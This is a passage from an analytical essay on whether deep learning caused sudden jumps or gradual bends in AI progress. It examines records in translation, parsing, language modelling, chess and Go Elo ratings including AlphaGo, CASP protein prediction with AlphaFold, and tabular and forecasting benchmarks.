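The raters saw isolated sentences, which probably favoured the network. The same issue mattered in 2018, when Microsoft researchers claimed that their Chinese–English system matched professional translators. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) re-examined the translations and argued that raters could miss a human translator's advantage if they didn't see the whole document. For example, a sentence can read well by itself but call a company by a different name than the previous sentence did. *A Set of Recommendations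 for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that the choice of raters and the way the reference translations are made can also affect the outcome, much as the choice of transcribers did for telephone calls.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that relies entirely on attention, relating all the words in a sentence to one another directly without having to process them in order. It beat the previous English–German record by two points with a fraction of the training computation. Its English–French result is less certain, because the paper gives 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another, and the lower score would put the Transformer slightly behind Google's 2016 system. Nearly every system in the 2018 WMT news task was a Transformer, according to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). General-purpose language models have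 since become leading entrants, and the report on the 2024 contest is subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

### A fast bend in translation

The English–German record rose by 2.3 points in 2015, 3.3 in 2016 and 2.1 in 2017. A straight line through the four records, including the phrase-based one from 2014, comes within 0.4 points of each. These steady gains fit a bend in the trend, since no single year stands out and progress didn't slow after the first winning network.

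The English–French scores come closer to a jump, since 3.7 of the 4.8 points gained between 2014 and 2017 came in 2016. But another neural system had reached 40.4 earlier that year, so Google's system added less than a point. Neural systems had been improving quickly while they still trailed phrase-based ones. Sutskever and colleagues list an earlier attention network at 28.5 on the same test, more than eight points below the best phrase-based system. This pattern fits a new method gradually overtaking an old one, which may also explain the bend on ImageNet.

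This argument is weakest on the earlier trend, because the series begins in 2014 and doesn't show how fast phrase-based systems had been improving. If they had been gaining one BLEU point a year on English–German, Google's 2016 result was 3.6 years ahead of trend; at half a point a year, it was more than nine years ahead. At either rate, the gains came steadily over three years rather than in a single leap, but the rate determines how sharply the trend bent. Converting the scores to error rates wouldn't help, since even an excellent translation scores far below 100 when it uses different words from the reference. A fast bend starting in 2014 or 2015 fits the evidence best.

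### Grammar and names

Two older tests kept the same sentences for many years, and their scores show no break in 2012. Both use the F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones.

In the Penn Treebank test, a program has to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Attention Is All You Need* lists scores for parsers from different years, and the best rose only from 92.1 in 2006 to 93.3 by 2016. The gap between the best score and 100 therefore shrank by about 1.6% a year. A neural parser from 2014 scored 88.3 when it trained only on the test's own training set of about 40,000 sentences, two points below one of the parsers from 2006. When it also trained on millions of sentences parsed by other programs, it reached 92.1, which matched the best score from 2006.

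The next large gain came from pretrained language models. Researchers first train such a model on a large body of ordinary text, usually to predict missing or upcoming words, and then use what it has learned in a task with far fewer labelled examples. ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, made the approach popular. That year, Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein tested a parser with and without ELMo's word representations. ELMo raised its score from 93.6 to 95.1, which cut the gap to a perfect score by about a quarter. A gain of that size would have taken about 17 years at the previous decade's rate. The record rose less suddenly, because Klein and other colleagues had already reached 94.7 in 2017 by combining parsers.

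CoNLL-2003 tests how well programs find the names of people, places and organisations in news stories. The winner of the original contest scored 88.8, and the record was 90.9 in 2009, 91.6 in 2016 and 91.9 in 2017. In 2018 ELMo reached 92.2, BERT 92.8 and a third pretrained model, Flair, 93.1. Progress had been so slow that this 1.2-point gain in a year came between five and six years early, if the trend is measured in logs of the gap. That is about as large as AlexNet's jump on the scale most favourable to AlexNet. The 2017 record had also used a pretrained language model, so the break on this test may have begun a year before the 2018 models appeared.

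Neither test compares methods trained on the same data, since pretrained models learn from vast amounts of additional text. But earlier parsers had used extra text too, with smaller gains. The Transformer's parsing score rose from 91.3 to 92.7 when 17 million automatically parsed sentences were added to its training data. The pretrained models evidently made much better use of unlabelled text, although the tests can't separate this from the effect of having more of it. Scores on both benchmarks have risen only slightly since, and have little room left to rise.

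### Gains that didn't add up in document search

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), by Timothy Armstrong and colleagues, examined a decade of published results on standard test collections for document search. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but it found little evidence that search had improved overall. The papers mostly compared new methods with weak baselines, often worse than the median system in the original contest, so they could report gains without coming near the best earlier results.

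Neural networks didn't immediately change this. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Wei Yang, Jimmy Lin and colleagues found no upward trend in results on one widely used news collection, and the best results were about ten years old. They also added five neural methods to a strong older system, and only one produced a significant improvement. Lin published a recantation later that year, after search systems built on BERT had beaten strong baselines. The jump in document search seems to have come with pretrained models, several years after papers began to claim one. Weak baselines have also been a problem in research on recommendation.

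### The early gain in predicting words

Language modelling, the prediction of the next word in a text, moved first. Its usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average ln p)

Here p is the probability the program gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 100 means the program's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better. Before neural networks, the standard method counted how often short word sequences appeared in the training text.

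Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2010 that a combination of recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and keep a memory of what came before, had about half the perplexity of a strong counting model. The networks also cut word errors by about 18% in a speech recogniser for newspaper text read aloud, compared with a counting model trained on the same amount of text. On the version of the Penn Treebank text that later papers adopted, a standard counting model has a perplexity of about 141. A single large recurrent network reached 78 in 2014, and another reached 57 in 2017. The gains after 2010 continued for years, which again looks more like a change in slope than a single jump, but one figure for counting models doesn't show the trend before 2010.

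Translation systems built on this work. Sutskever and colleagues describe the part of their system that produces the translation as essentially a recurrent language model that also uses the original sentence. When they reversed the order of the English input words, perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7 and BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6. But the two measures don't always improve together. One training technique used in the Transformer worsened its perplexity but improved its BLEU score. Early gains in word prediction suggested what networks could do with text, but they didn't guarantee equally early gains on other tasks.

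### Why text came later

The delay was partly technical. The deep networks of 2012 took inputs of a fixed size, such as a photograph scaled to a set number of pixels, whereas sentences vary in length and a translation can be longer or shorter than the original. Speech researchers had avoided this problem by using their networks only to score short, equal stretches of sound, but translation needed a network that could handle whole sequences.

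Such networks also took a lot of computation to train. Sutskever and colleagues needed about ten days on eight GPUs, whereas AlexNet took a week on two. Google's basic English–French network took six days on 96 GPUs.

A shortage of labelled data probably held back the analysis of grammar and names more than a shortage of computing power did. ImageNet's contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, while the Penn Treebank had about 40,000 training sentences, which experts had to analyse by hand. Translation had millions of sentence pairs, because people already translate documents for other purposes, and it switched to neural networks first. Pretraining then reduced the need for labels, which would explain why the remaining tasks followed around 2018. Older methods may also have had a better starting point in text than in images, because words, unlike pixels, carry meaning on their own.

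Deep networks didn't lead in translation until 2015, four years after their gains on telephone calls, so the records don't fit the order given by Leech and colleagues, who put translation ahead of speech. Ott and colleagues suggest that the cluster of large gains on text in 2018 and 2019 may reflect a sharp improvement in language systems whose benchmarks still had room for higher scores. The cluster could also reflect the many new text benchmarks introduced in those years, since large gains often come soon after a benchmark's release. The fixed tests are better evidence, and they support a real improvement around 2018 in analysing text, though not in translation, where the record had been climbing quickly for three years.

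## Playing Go and chess

Researchers measure a board game program by its results against other players, because board games have no fixed set of test questions. In chess, the best programs improved at a fairly steady pace for decades. In Go, the best programs' performance rose abruptly in October 2015, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat a professional player.

### What an Elo rating measures

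The physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised the usual rating system. It converts the difference D between two players' ratings into an expected score, the share of the points the stronger player should win, with a draw worth half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so a program rated 2,800 on one list isn't necessarily as good as one rated 2,800 on another.

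Each additional 400 Elo points between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale of the same kind as the one that corrects for S-shaped accuracy scores, and it has no fixed ceiling. Constantin (2017) points out in *Performance Trends in AI* that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the ratio of expected scores.

### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play thousands of games on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* takes the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumes a linear trend and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on that trend. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimates that ratings rose about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. She also cites a 1994 estimate of about 40 points a year since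 1960.

The largest departure from the trend came in 2008, when ratings rose about 250 points in one year instead of the usual 50, which put them four years ahead. The association had moved some programs to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, about half of the gain. Much of the rest probably came from a new version of the program Rybka, because ratings also jumped on two other lists whose computers hadn't changed. Grace found almost no progress in the next four years.

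Chess programs of that period searched possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula that programmers wrote and tuned by hand. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the formula with a deep network trained entirely by playing against itself. It won 28 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Critics objected to the time limits and computer settings DeepMind chose for Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games under more normal conditions, AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost six, a lead of only 52 points. AlphaZero also ran on special chips, so neither match compared the methods on equal hardware.

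Stockfish provides a fairer comparison. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network that could run on ordinary processors, and tested it against the same program with the hand-written formula. The version with the network rated about 93 points higher over 60,000 fast games. That is just under two years of progress at the earlier rate, while AlphaZero's leads equal one or two years. Draws may hide some of the improvement, since even a much better program can't gain many points if its opponent draws most games.

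### Go before AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but Go has no equally simple method. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Each rank of difference is worth about one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start.

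In the 1990s the best programs played talented young people for prizes in the Ing Challenge, with large handicaps in the programs' favour. Grace finds that the programs improved by a bit less than one stone a year, but unevenly. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, about three years ahead of the trend, and at another point it didn't change for three years. Some of this unevenness came from the rules, which only let the handicap change two stones at a time.

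Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, let programs judge a position without a formula. The program plays out thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position and counts how many each side wins. It then spends more time on the moves with the best results. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* calls the method a "paradigm shift". According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, programs first reached and held low dan ranks on KGS, an online Go server, in 2009. One of the best, Zen, then gained close to one dan a year until 2013.

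This was little faster than progress in the Ing Challenge. Monte Carlo tree search may have restored an earlier pace after a slow period, but this is hard to check because the challenge ended in 2000 and ratings from before programs played on KGS are poor. In the tournament reported in AlphaGo's 2016 *Nature* paper, GNU Go, which used the older methods, had a rating of 431, and Crazy Stone, the strongest program other than AlphaGo, had a rating of 1,929. If GNU Go represents the best play before 2006, programs gained about 1,500 points in nine years, or 166 a year.

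### The size of AlphaGo's step

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of deep network. A policy network, trained first on games from KGS, suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated which side would win from a position. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, although Fan won two of five faster informal games.

The *Nature* paper gives AlphaGo's ratings on different amounts of hardware. It equates one dan on KGS with about 230 Elo points, so Zen, which improved by one dan a year, gained about 230 points a year. The table compares AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone with that pace and with the slower average since 2006.

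| AlphaGo's hardware | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress at 230 points a year | Years of progress at 166 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 processors, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 48 processors, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 809 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

The version of AlphaGo in the last row, which ran on a large cluster, beat Fan Hui. The rival programs were recent versions, so the correction for elapsed time is less than a year. If Go programs had been gaining only 115 points a year just before AlphaGo, the version with eight GPUs would have been more than eight years ahead.

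### How much was hardware

The main objection is that AlphaGo used far more computing power than its rivals. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argues that the single-GPU version was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, which had no GPUs. He also notes that hardware alone raised AlphaGo from roughly 2,200 points (amateur level) to well over 3,000 (professional level).

Removing most of the GPUs shrinks the step, but the one-GPU result is weak support for the objection. With one GPU, AlphaGo still led by 252 points, which gives an expected score of 81% and is more than a slight advantage. Adding a second GPU raised its rating by 557 points, while going from two to eight added only 152. The networks were probably too slow to keep up with the search on one GPU, so that result reflects a system working badly as well as modest hardware. Even the two-GPU version was at least three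 and a half years ahead.

Crazy Stone might also have improved with more hardware. Go programs of its kind gained about 100 points each time their computing power doubled, though the gains shrank as the programs got stronger. At 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have needed nearly 800 times its computing power to match AlphaGo with eight GPUs. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors, so AlphaGo could probably do a few dozen times as much arithmetic with its GPUs. If the advantage was 32-fold, or five doublings, it would account for about 500 of the 961 points, leaving about 460, or two to three years of progress.

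That adjustment may favor Crazy Stone too much, because Crazy Stone's method couldn't easily use GPUs. In the *Nature* paper's tests, removing AlphaGo's large policy and value networks lowered its rating from 2,890 to 1,457 on the same machine. This reduced version was weaker than Crazy Stone, so the drop exaggerates how much the networks improved on the best older programs, but it shows that the hardware was of little use without them. After adjusting for hardware, AlphaGo was probably two to six years ahead of trend, a range that includes the best estimate for AlexNet.

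### When ratings exaggerate the gap

Elo assumes that one number can describe a player's strength. A program that learns by playing earlier versions of itself may become very good at exploiting mistakes that other opponents don't make, so its rating can rise faster than its results against those opponents justify. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included matches against humans when calculating AlphaGo's ratings, which would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

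Lopsided results also make ratings imprecise. AlphaGo on a single machine lost one of 495 games against other programs. Against a single opponent, that record would imply a lead of 1,077 rating points, and three more losses would reduce it to 836. The handicap games are a better check on the size of the lead. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four free moves and still won 77% of the games, so its lead was worth at least four ranks, and self-play can't have created most of it.

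### A jump or a bend

AlphaGo kept improving quickly. Silver and colleagues rate the October 2015 version at 3,144 and the March 2016 version, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1, at 3,739. That 595-point gain took five months and would have taken two and a half years at Zen's pace. By October 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, had reached 5,185.

The average gain over those two years was about 1,000 points a year, more than four times Zen's pace. The later ratings are less reliable because no human could seriously test the programs, but more hardware during play doesn't explain them. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Zero used four. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player,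 in May 2017.

Other programs were improving too. Brundage reports that Facebook's program, which also used deep networks, gained two or three dan within a few months. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Developers outside DeepMind were therefore already adopting neural networks, which makes it more likely that progress sped up than that it made a single jump.

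AlphaGo's advance looks smaller when compared with a longer trend. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted superhuman play in about four years, which Brundage counts as only one year off. Programs then improved more slowly than the trend, so part of AlphaGo's gain was catching up. Handicaps against professionals also suggest a modest step. Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap in 2013, and AlphaGo beat Lee without one three years later. At a rate of one stone a year, AlphaGo's win came about a year early, or two or three years early if Ishida, who was well past his best, was one or two stones weaker than Lee. However, one game against Ishida is weak evidence.

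### Why Go jumped and chess didn't

Neural networks that could judge positions and suggest moves had more to add in Go than in chess. Chess programmers had spent decades improving formulas that already judged positions well, and their programs had overtaken the best human players long before AlphaZero. Go programmers had no formula that judged positions comparably well.

Investment also rose more suddenly in Go. Individuals, pairs or small university groups built most earlier programs, whereas Brundage estimates that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. DeepMind used an unusually large amount of computation to train it, much of which turned out to be avoidable. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that his program KataGo reached the level of a strong professional, or slightly better, after a week of training on several dozen GPUs.

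The chess series also leaves out IBM's Deep Blue, the project most like AlphaGo, because the Swedish association tests programs on standard computers. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with special chips that, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025), could evaluate 200 million positions a second. No program on an ordinary personal computer won a match against a reigning world champion until 2006. A chess record that included Deep Blue would therefore probably show a jump equal to several years of progress in 1997, long before deep learning.

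Better software later made Deep Blue's chips unnecessary. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, which predates Stockfish's use of a neural network, would be rated about 3,000 on a personal computer from 1997, above Kasparov's level. The best programs now play far better than any human in both games. However, researchers have trained opponents that usually beat the Go program KataGo by exploiting particular weaknesses, even though human amateurs can beat those opponents.

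## Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so researchers have long tried to compute it from the protein's sequence of amino acids. On the hardest proteins, the best score in the field's main contest changed little for years and then more than doubled between 2016 and 2020. DeepMind, which also built AlphaGo, set the record in 2018 with AlphaFold and again in 2020 with AlphaFold 2.

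### A contest with unpublished answers

John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up the contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), in 1994, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. It takes place every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but haven't published, so teams can't tune their programs to the answers, which is also true of NIST's face recognition tests. Teams usually have three weeks to submit their predicted structures, known as models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing who submitted them.

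The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A model with 30%, 50%, 75% and 95% of its amino acids within those distances would score 62.5. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of the 2018 round by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), reports that a random model typically scores between 20 and 30. A model that scores above about 50 usually has the overall fold right, and one above about 75 also has many of the finer details right. In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) estimate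 that experimental errors put the practical ceiling near 90.

A protein's structure is much easier to predict when a laboratory has already solved the structure of a related protein, which can serve as a template. The hardest category, free modelling, contains the targets for which nobody can detect a template from the sequence.

### A flat stretch and a first rise

According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the highest median score over all targets, easy and hard, rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, then stagnated. Kryshtafovych and colleagues likewise describe very limited overall improvement in most rounds shortly before 2018, although some narrower measures improved. For the hardest category, the usual series is the best team's median score in each round. Our World in Data's *Top accuracy of protein structure predictions at CASP competitions* (2026)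 takes this series from the AI Index. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best score as around 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87.0 in 2020.

Predictions of contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein, had started to improve before predictions of the final structures did. Many species have slightly different versions of the same protein. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, which is known as co-evolution. Researchers can therefore predict contacts by lining up the sequences and looking for positions that change together.

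For many years the method worked badly. Only about 20% of the contacts that programs predicted most confidently were real, partly because some correlations are indirect. If one amino acid touches a second and the second touches a third, the first and third also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Statistical methods that consider all the pairs at once can separate direct from indirect correlations. With their help, the best precision rose to 26.7% in 2014 (*Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*) and to 47% in 2016.

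Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the 2016 gain one of the biggest in any measure in the contest's history. They attribute it mainly to the better statistics, together with largely conventional machine learning. Some teams were already testing deep networks for the purpose, but these produced a clear gain only in 2018, when precision reached 70% and deep learning was the main source of the improvement. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hardest targets in 2018, describe the results of 2016 and 2018 as "2 consecutive huge transformations" in their slides, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*.

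### What the two AlphaFold systems changed

The deep networks of 2018 treated contact prediction as an image recognition problem. The possible contacts in a protein of 300 amino acids form a 300-by-300 grid. By training on proteins with known structures, a network can learn to fill in this grid much as it would learn to label the pixels of a photograph.

AlphaFold predicted distances as well as contacts. A contact only means that two amino acids are within about eight ångströms of each other, whereas probabilities for different distances also give information about pairs that are further apart. The system turned these probabilities into a scoring function that favoured structures with the predicted distances, then searched for a structure with a good score. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes three versions of this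 procedure, all of which combined the predictions of three networks. Other teams also predicted distances, but AlphaFold's structures were the most accurate overall.

AlphaFold 2 replaced the separate search with a network that produced atom positions directly. Training could therefore adjust the whole system to reduce errors in the final structure rather than in an intermediate table of distances. The network used attention, the technique behind the Transformer, to relate different sequences and parts of the protein to one another. Its design also accounted for symmetry, since turning or moving a whole protein doesn't change its shape. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* asks in its subtitle whether "attention and symmetries" are all the task needs.

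Better contact prediction doesn't seem to explain the gain in 2020. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives the best precision as 74.4% in 2018, a little above the other estimate, and 75.1% in 2020, but the best team's score on the hardest targets rose by 27 points between those rounds. When the organisers added a task for refining rough models in 2008, they believed that only simulations of the forces between atoms could make models accurate at the atomic level. AlphaFold 2 contradicted that assumption in 2020, when no refined model came close to the accuracy it achieved directly.

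The improvement was useful outside the contest's scoring. X-ray crystallographers often need an approximate model of a protein before they can work out its structure from their measurements. In earlier rounds, assessors had not tested models of the hardest targets for this purpose because almost none were good enough. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* calls the quality of AlphaFold 2's models a "step change" and reports that, for the first time, laboratories solved some of the contest's structures with the help of submitted models.

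### How many years early

The years-of-progress measure is very unstable here because the trend before 2014 was nearly flat. When a 20-point gain is divided by a rate close to zero, a small change in the rate greatly changes the number of years. The table treats the 2016 and 2018 scores as exactly 40 and 60, and compares the AlphaFold results with several possible earlier rates.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | AlphaFold, years early in 2018 | AlphaFold 2, years early in 2020 |
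|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat before 2014 (assumed rate) | 0.5 | 38 | 52 |
| Average for 2006–2016, if the 2006 score was 30 | 1 | 18 | 25 |
| Average for 2006–2016, if the 2006 score was 20 | 2 | 8 | 11.5 |
| 2014–2016 only, if the 2014 score was 30 | 5 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2016–2018 only | 10 | – | 0.7 |

The best team in 2006 almost certainly scored at least 20, the bottom of the range for a random model. The average gain over the next ten years was therefore at most about two points a year. Even at that rate, AlphaFold was eight years ahead of the trend and AlphaFold 2 more than eleven. If the 2006 score was above about 23, both results pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump. Including 2014 and 2016 in a long-run average barely changes this conclusion.

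AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 look much less like jumps if progress had already sped up before them. If the score rose by ten points between 2014 and 2016, AlphaFold was only two years ahead of the trend. If the 2016 and 2018 results count as a faster period under AI Impacts' rule, AlphaFold 2 was less than a year ahead.

Contact precision supports a period of faster progress, and its early values are better established. It rose by about ten percentage points a year between 2014 and 2016, so the 23-point gain in 2018 came only 0.3 years ahead of that trend. The 2016 gain was more surprising. If precision was 20% in 2012, it rose by about 3.4 points a year until 2014, and the 2016 result came four years ahead of that slower trend. A forecaster who followed contact precision would have had a warning of faster progress two years before AlphaFold.

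How early AlphaFold 2 was also depends on the scale. Relative to the trend from 2016 to 2018, it was 0.7 years early with progress measured in points, and 3.5 years early using the logarithm of the gap between the score and 100. Measuring the gap to the practical ceiling of 90 makes it seven years early, but that estimate is sensitive to the choice of ceiling, which is approximate and only three points above AlphaFold 2's score of 87. Still, points probably understate the gain, because the score left so little room for improvement.

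### Correcting for the difficulty of the targets

Each round uses new proteins, so easier targets can raise scores and harder ones can hide progress. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* notes that targets since 2014 have tended to be much larger. Assessors also decide whether to score a protein whole or in parts, based partly on whether any team fitted the parts together correctly. As teams get better at this, assessors may score larger and more complicated pieces.

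To correct for difficulty, the assessors compare each target with the most similar protein whose structure is known. They rank the targets by how much of the target the known structure covers and by how closely the two sequences match, then average the two ranks. They plot the score of the best model for each target against the target's difficulty and fit a line for each round, which lets them compare rounds at the same level of difficulty.

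Before 2018 these lines started near 90 for the easiest targets and dropped sharply for the hardest. In 2018 the line stayed above 60 even for the hardest targets, and in 2020 it fell only from about 95 to about 85. The gain for the hardest targets between 2018 and 2020 is therefore at most about 25 points after the correction, close to the 27 points without it. The lines don't match the best team's median exactly, because they use the best model any team submitted for each target.

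Easier targets don't explain the 2018 gain either. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only very small differences in the average difficulty of the free-modelling targets in 2014, 2016 and 2018. The corrected score for 2020 may even be too low, because the hardest targets tended to have poorer experimental data, and some of the remaining disagreement between the predicted and experimental structures probably came from the experimental ones. For one of the lowest-scoring targets, the best predicted structures fitted the experimental data better than the experimental structure did.

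This correction still doesn't make results from different years fully comparable, because teams can train on any published structure and the sequence databases keep growing. Sequences of DNA from soil, seawater and other environments had only a modest effect in 2018, so they are unlikely to explain most of that year's gain. But part of the long-term improvement must come from better data.

### One team or the whole field

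The 2018 gain was widespread. Several groups predicted contacts with a precision close to 70%, and the average score of the six best groups on each target rose almost as strikingly as the record. The trend would have turned upwards even without DeepMind. Together with the progress in 2016, this fits a bend in the trend better than an isolated jump.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of everyone else. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, other groups had a better model for only four targets, despite having improved substantially themselves. Automatic servers, none of them DeepMind's, did about as well in 2020 as the best of all groups had done in 2018. Without AlphaFold 2 the record would probably have kept rising, but by much less. The most plausible reading is that progress began to speed up between 2014 and 2016, with an additional jump in 2020. The contest takes place only every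 two years, so neither change can be dated more precisely.

Later rounds can't show whether the faster pace would have continued, because the score can barely rise any further. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score above 90 for the best models of single proteins in 2020, a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024. The Xinhua news report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) cites the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin as saying that its joint team with Nankai University came first in predicting single proteins in the latest round, CASP17 in 2026.

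### The same event as the earlier breaks?

AlphaFold's methods came from the same line of research as the earlier gains in speech and images. The 2018 networks for predicting contacts were related to ResNet, and the attention mechanism in AlphaFold 2 came from research on translation. Researchers also began applying deep learning to proteins at about the same time as to photographs. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first use of deep learning to predict contacts in the contest to 2012, the year of AlexNet.

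In 2012 contact precision was still about as low as it had been for years. Scores broke away from their earlier trend years later, and the first part of the rise came mainly from statistical methods. Deep networks became much more useful after researchers learned to extract direct correlations from related sequences, which gave the networks better information. The break in protein prediction is a late result of the same change in methods, but it isn't further evidence that performance jumped around 2012.

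The date of a jump can differ greatly between related tasks. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved little in 2020 but enormously in 2022, when teams applied AlphaFold's methods to them. For RNA, a different kind of chain molecule, deep learning was still no better than traditional methods in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures, which leaves the networks with too little to learn from.

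## Tables, time series and recommendations

Deep learning was also slow to overtake older methods on kinds of data other than RNA. In the 2010s it took no clear lead in predictions from tables, such as a bank's records of its borrowers, and its gains in forecasting and recommendation were small or doubtful. This suggests that the change of the early 2010s did not reach every kind of data.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) note in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* that tables had no standard benchmark comparable to ImageNet. Most of the evidence in this section instead comes from comparisons of many methods at a single point in time, which show whether deep learning was ahead but not how fast the best scores were rising.

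### Decision trees and tables

Each row of a table is an example and each column is a measurement. To predict whether a new borrower will repay, a bank might use a table with a row for each past borrower and columns for age, income and debts. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single columns, such as whether income is above $30,000. One tree is usually inaccurate, so boosting trains many small trees, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that boosted trees had dominated predictions from tables for 20 years.

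Grinsztajn and his co-authors compared three tree methods with four neural networks, two of them Transformers adapted to tables. They used 45 datasets from varied fields and limited the main training sets to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 random combinations of the methods' settings on each dataset, which took 20,000 hours of computing in total. The tree methods were ahead however many combinations they tried, and the gap stayed wide even after hundreds of trials.

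Most of the gap remained on tables with only numerical columns, so categorical columns, such as a borrower's occupation, were not the networks' main weakness. The study is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the gap, because it rescaled the scores on each dataset before averaging them.

Papers that introduced new neural networks for tabular data usually claimed that the networks matched or beat tree-based models. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite earlier work in which most of these networks seemed to do poorly on datasets that their inventors hadn't used. A history based only on the inventors' own results could therefore show a jump in performance that didn't happen.

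### Two forecasting contests

In the M competitions, forecasters predict the next values of a series, such as monthly sales, from its past values. The fourth, M4, ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. Six entries relied on machine learning alone. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of them beat a standard combination of statistical forecasts, and only one beat a simple rule that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season.

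The winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a statistical method that tracks a series' current level by giving recent values more weight. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes how it worked. For a series with one seasonal pattern, the level is updated as follows:

level now = α × (latest value / seasonal factor) + (1 − α) × previous level

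Suppose December sales are 120. December usually runs 20% above average, so its seasonal factor is 1.2 and the adjusted value is 120 / 1.2 = 100. If the previous level was 90 and α is 0.3, the new level is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 90 = 93. A recurrent network then predicts how the series will move relative to that level. If it predicts growth of 2% for January and January's seasonal factor is 0.8, the forecast is 93 × 1.02 × 0.8, or about 76.

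Each series had its own seasonal factors and α, while many series shared the network's weights. Training adjusted the per-series values and the shared weights together, so the network could learn from thousands of series without having to model each one's seasonal pattern.

This hybrid's average error was nearly 10% lower than the combination benchmark's. That gap overstates its lead over statistical methods. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) cites later work in which the median of four statistical forecasts was about as accurate as the winner.

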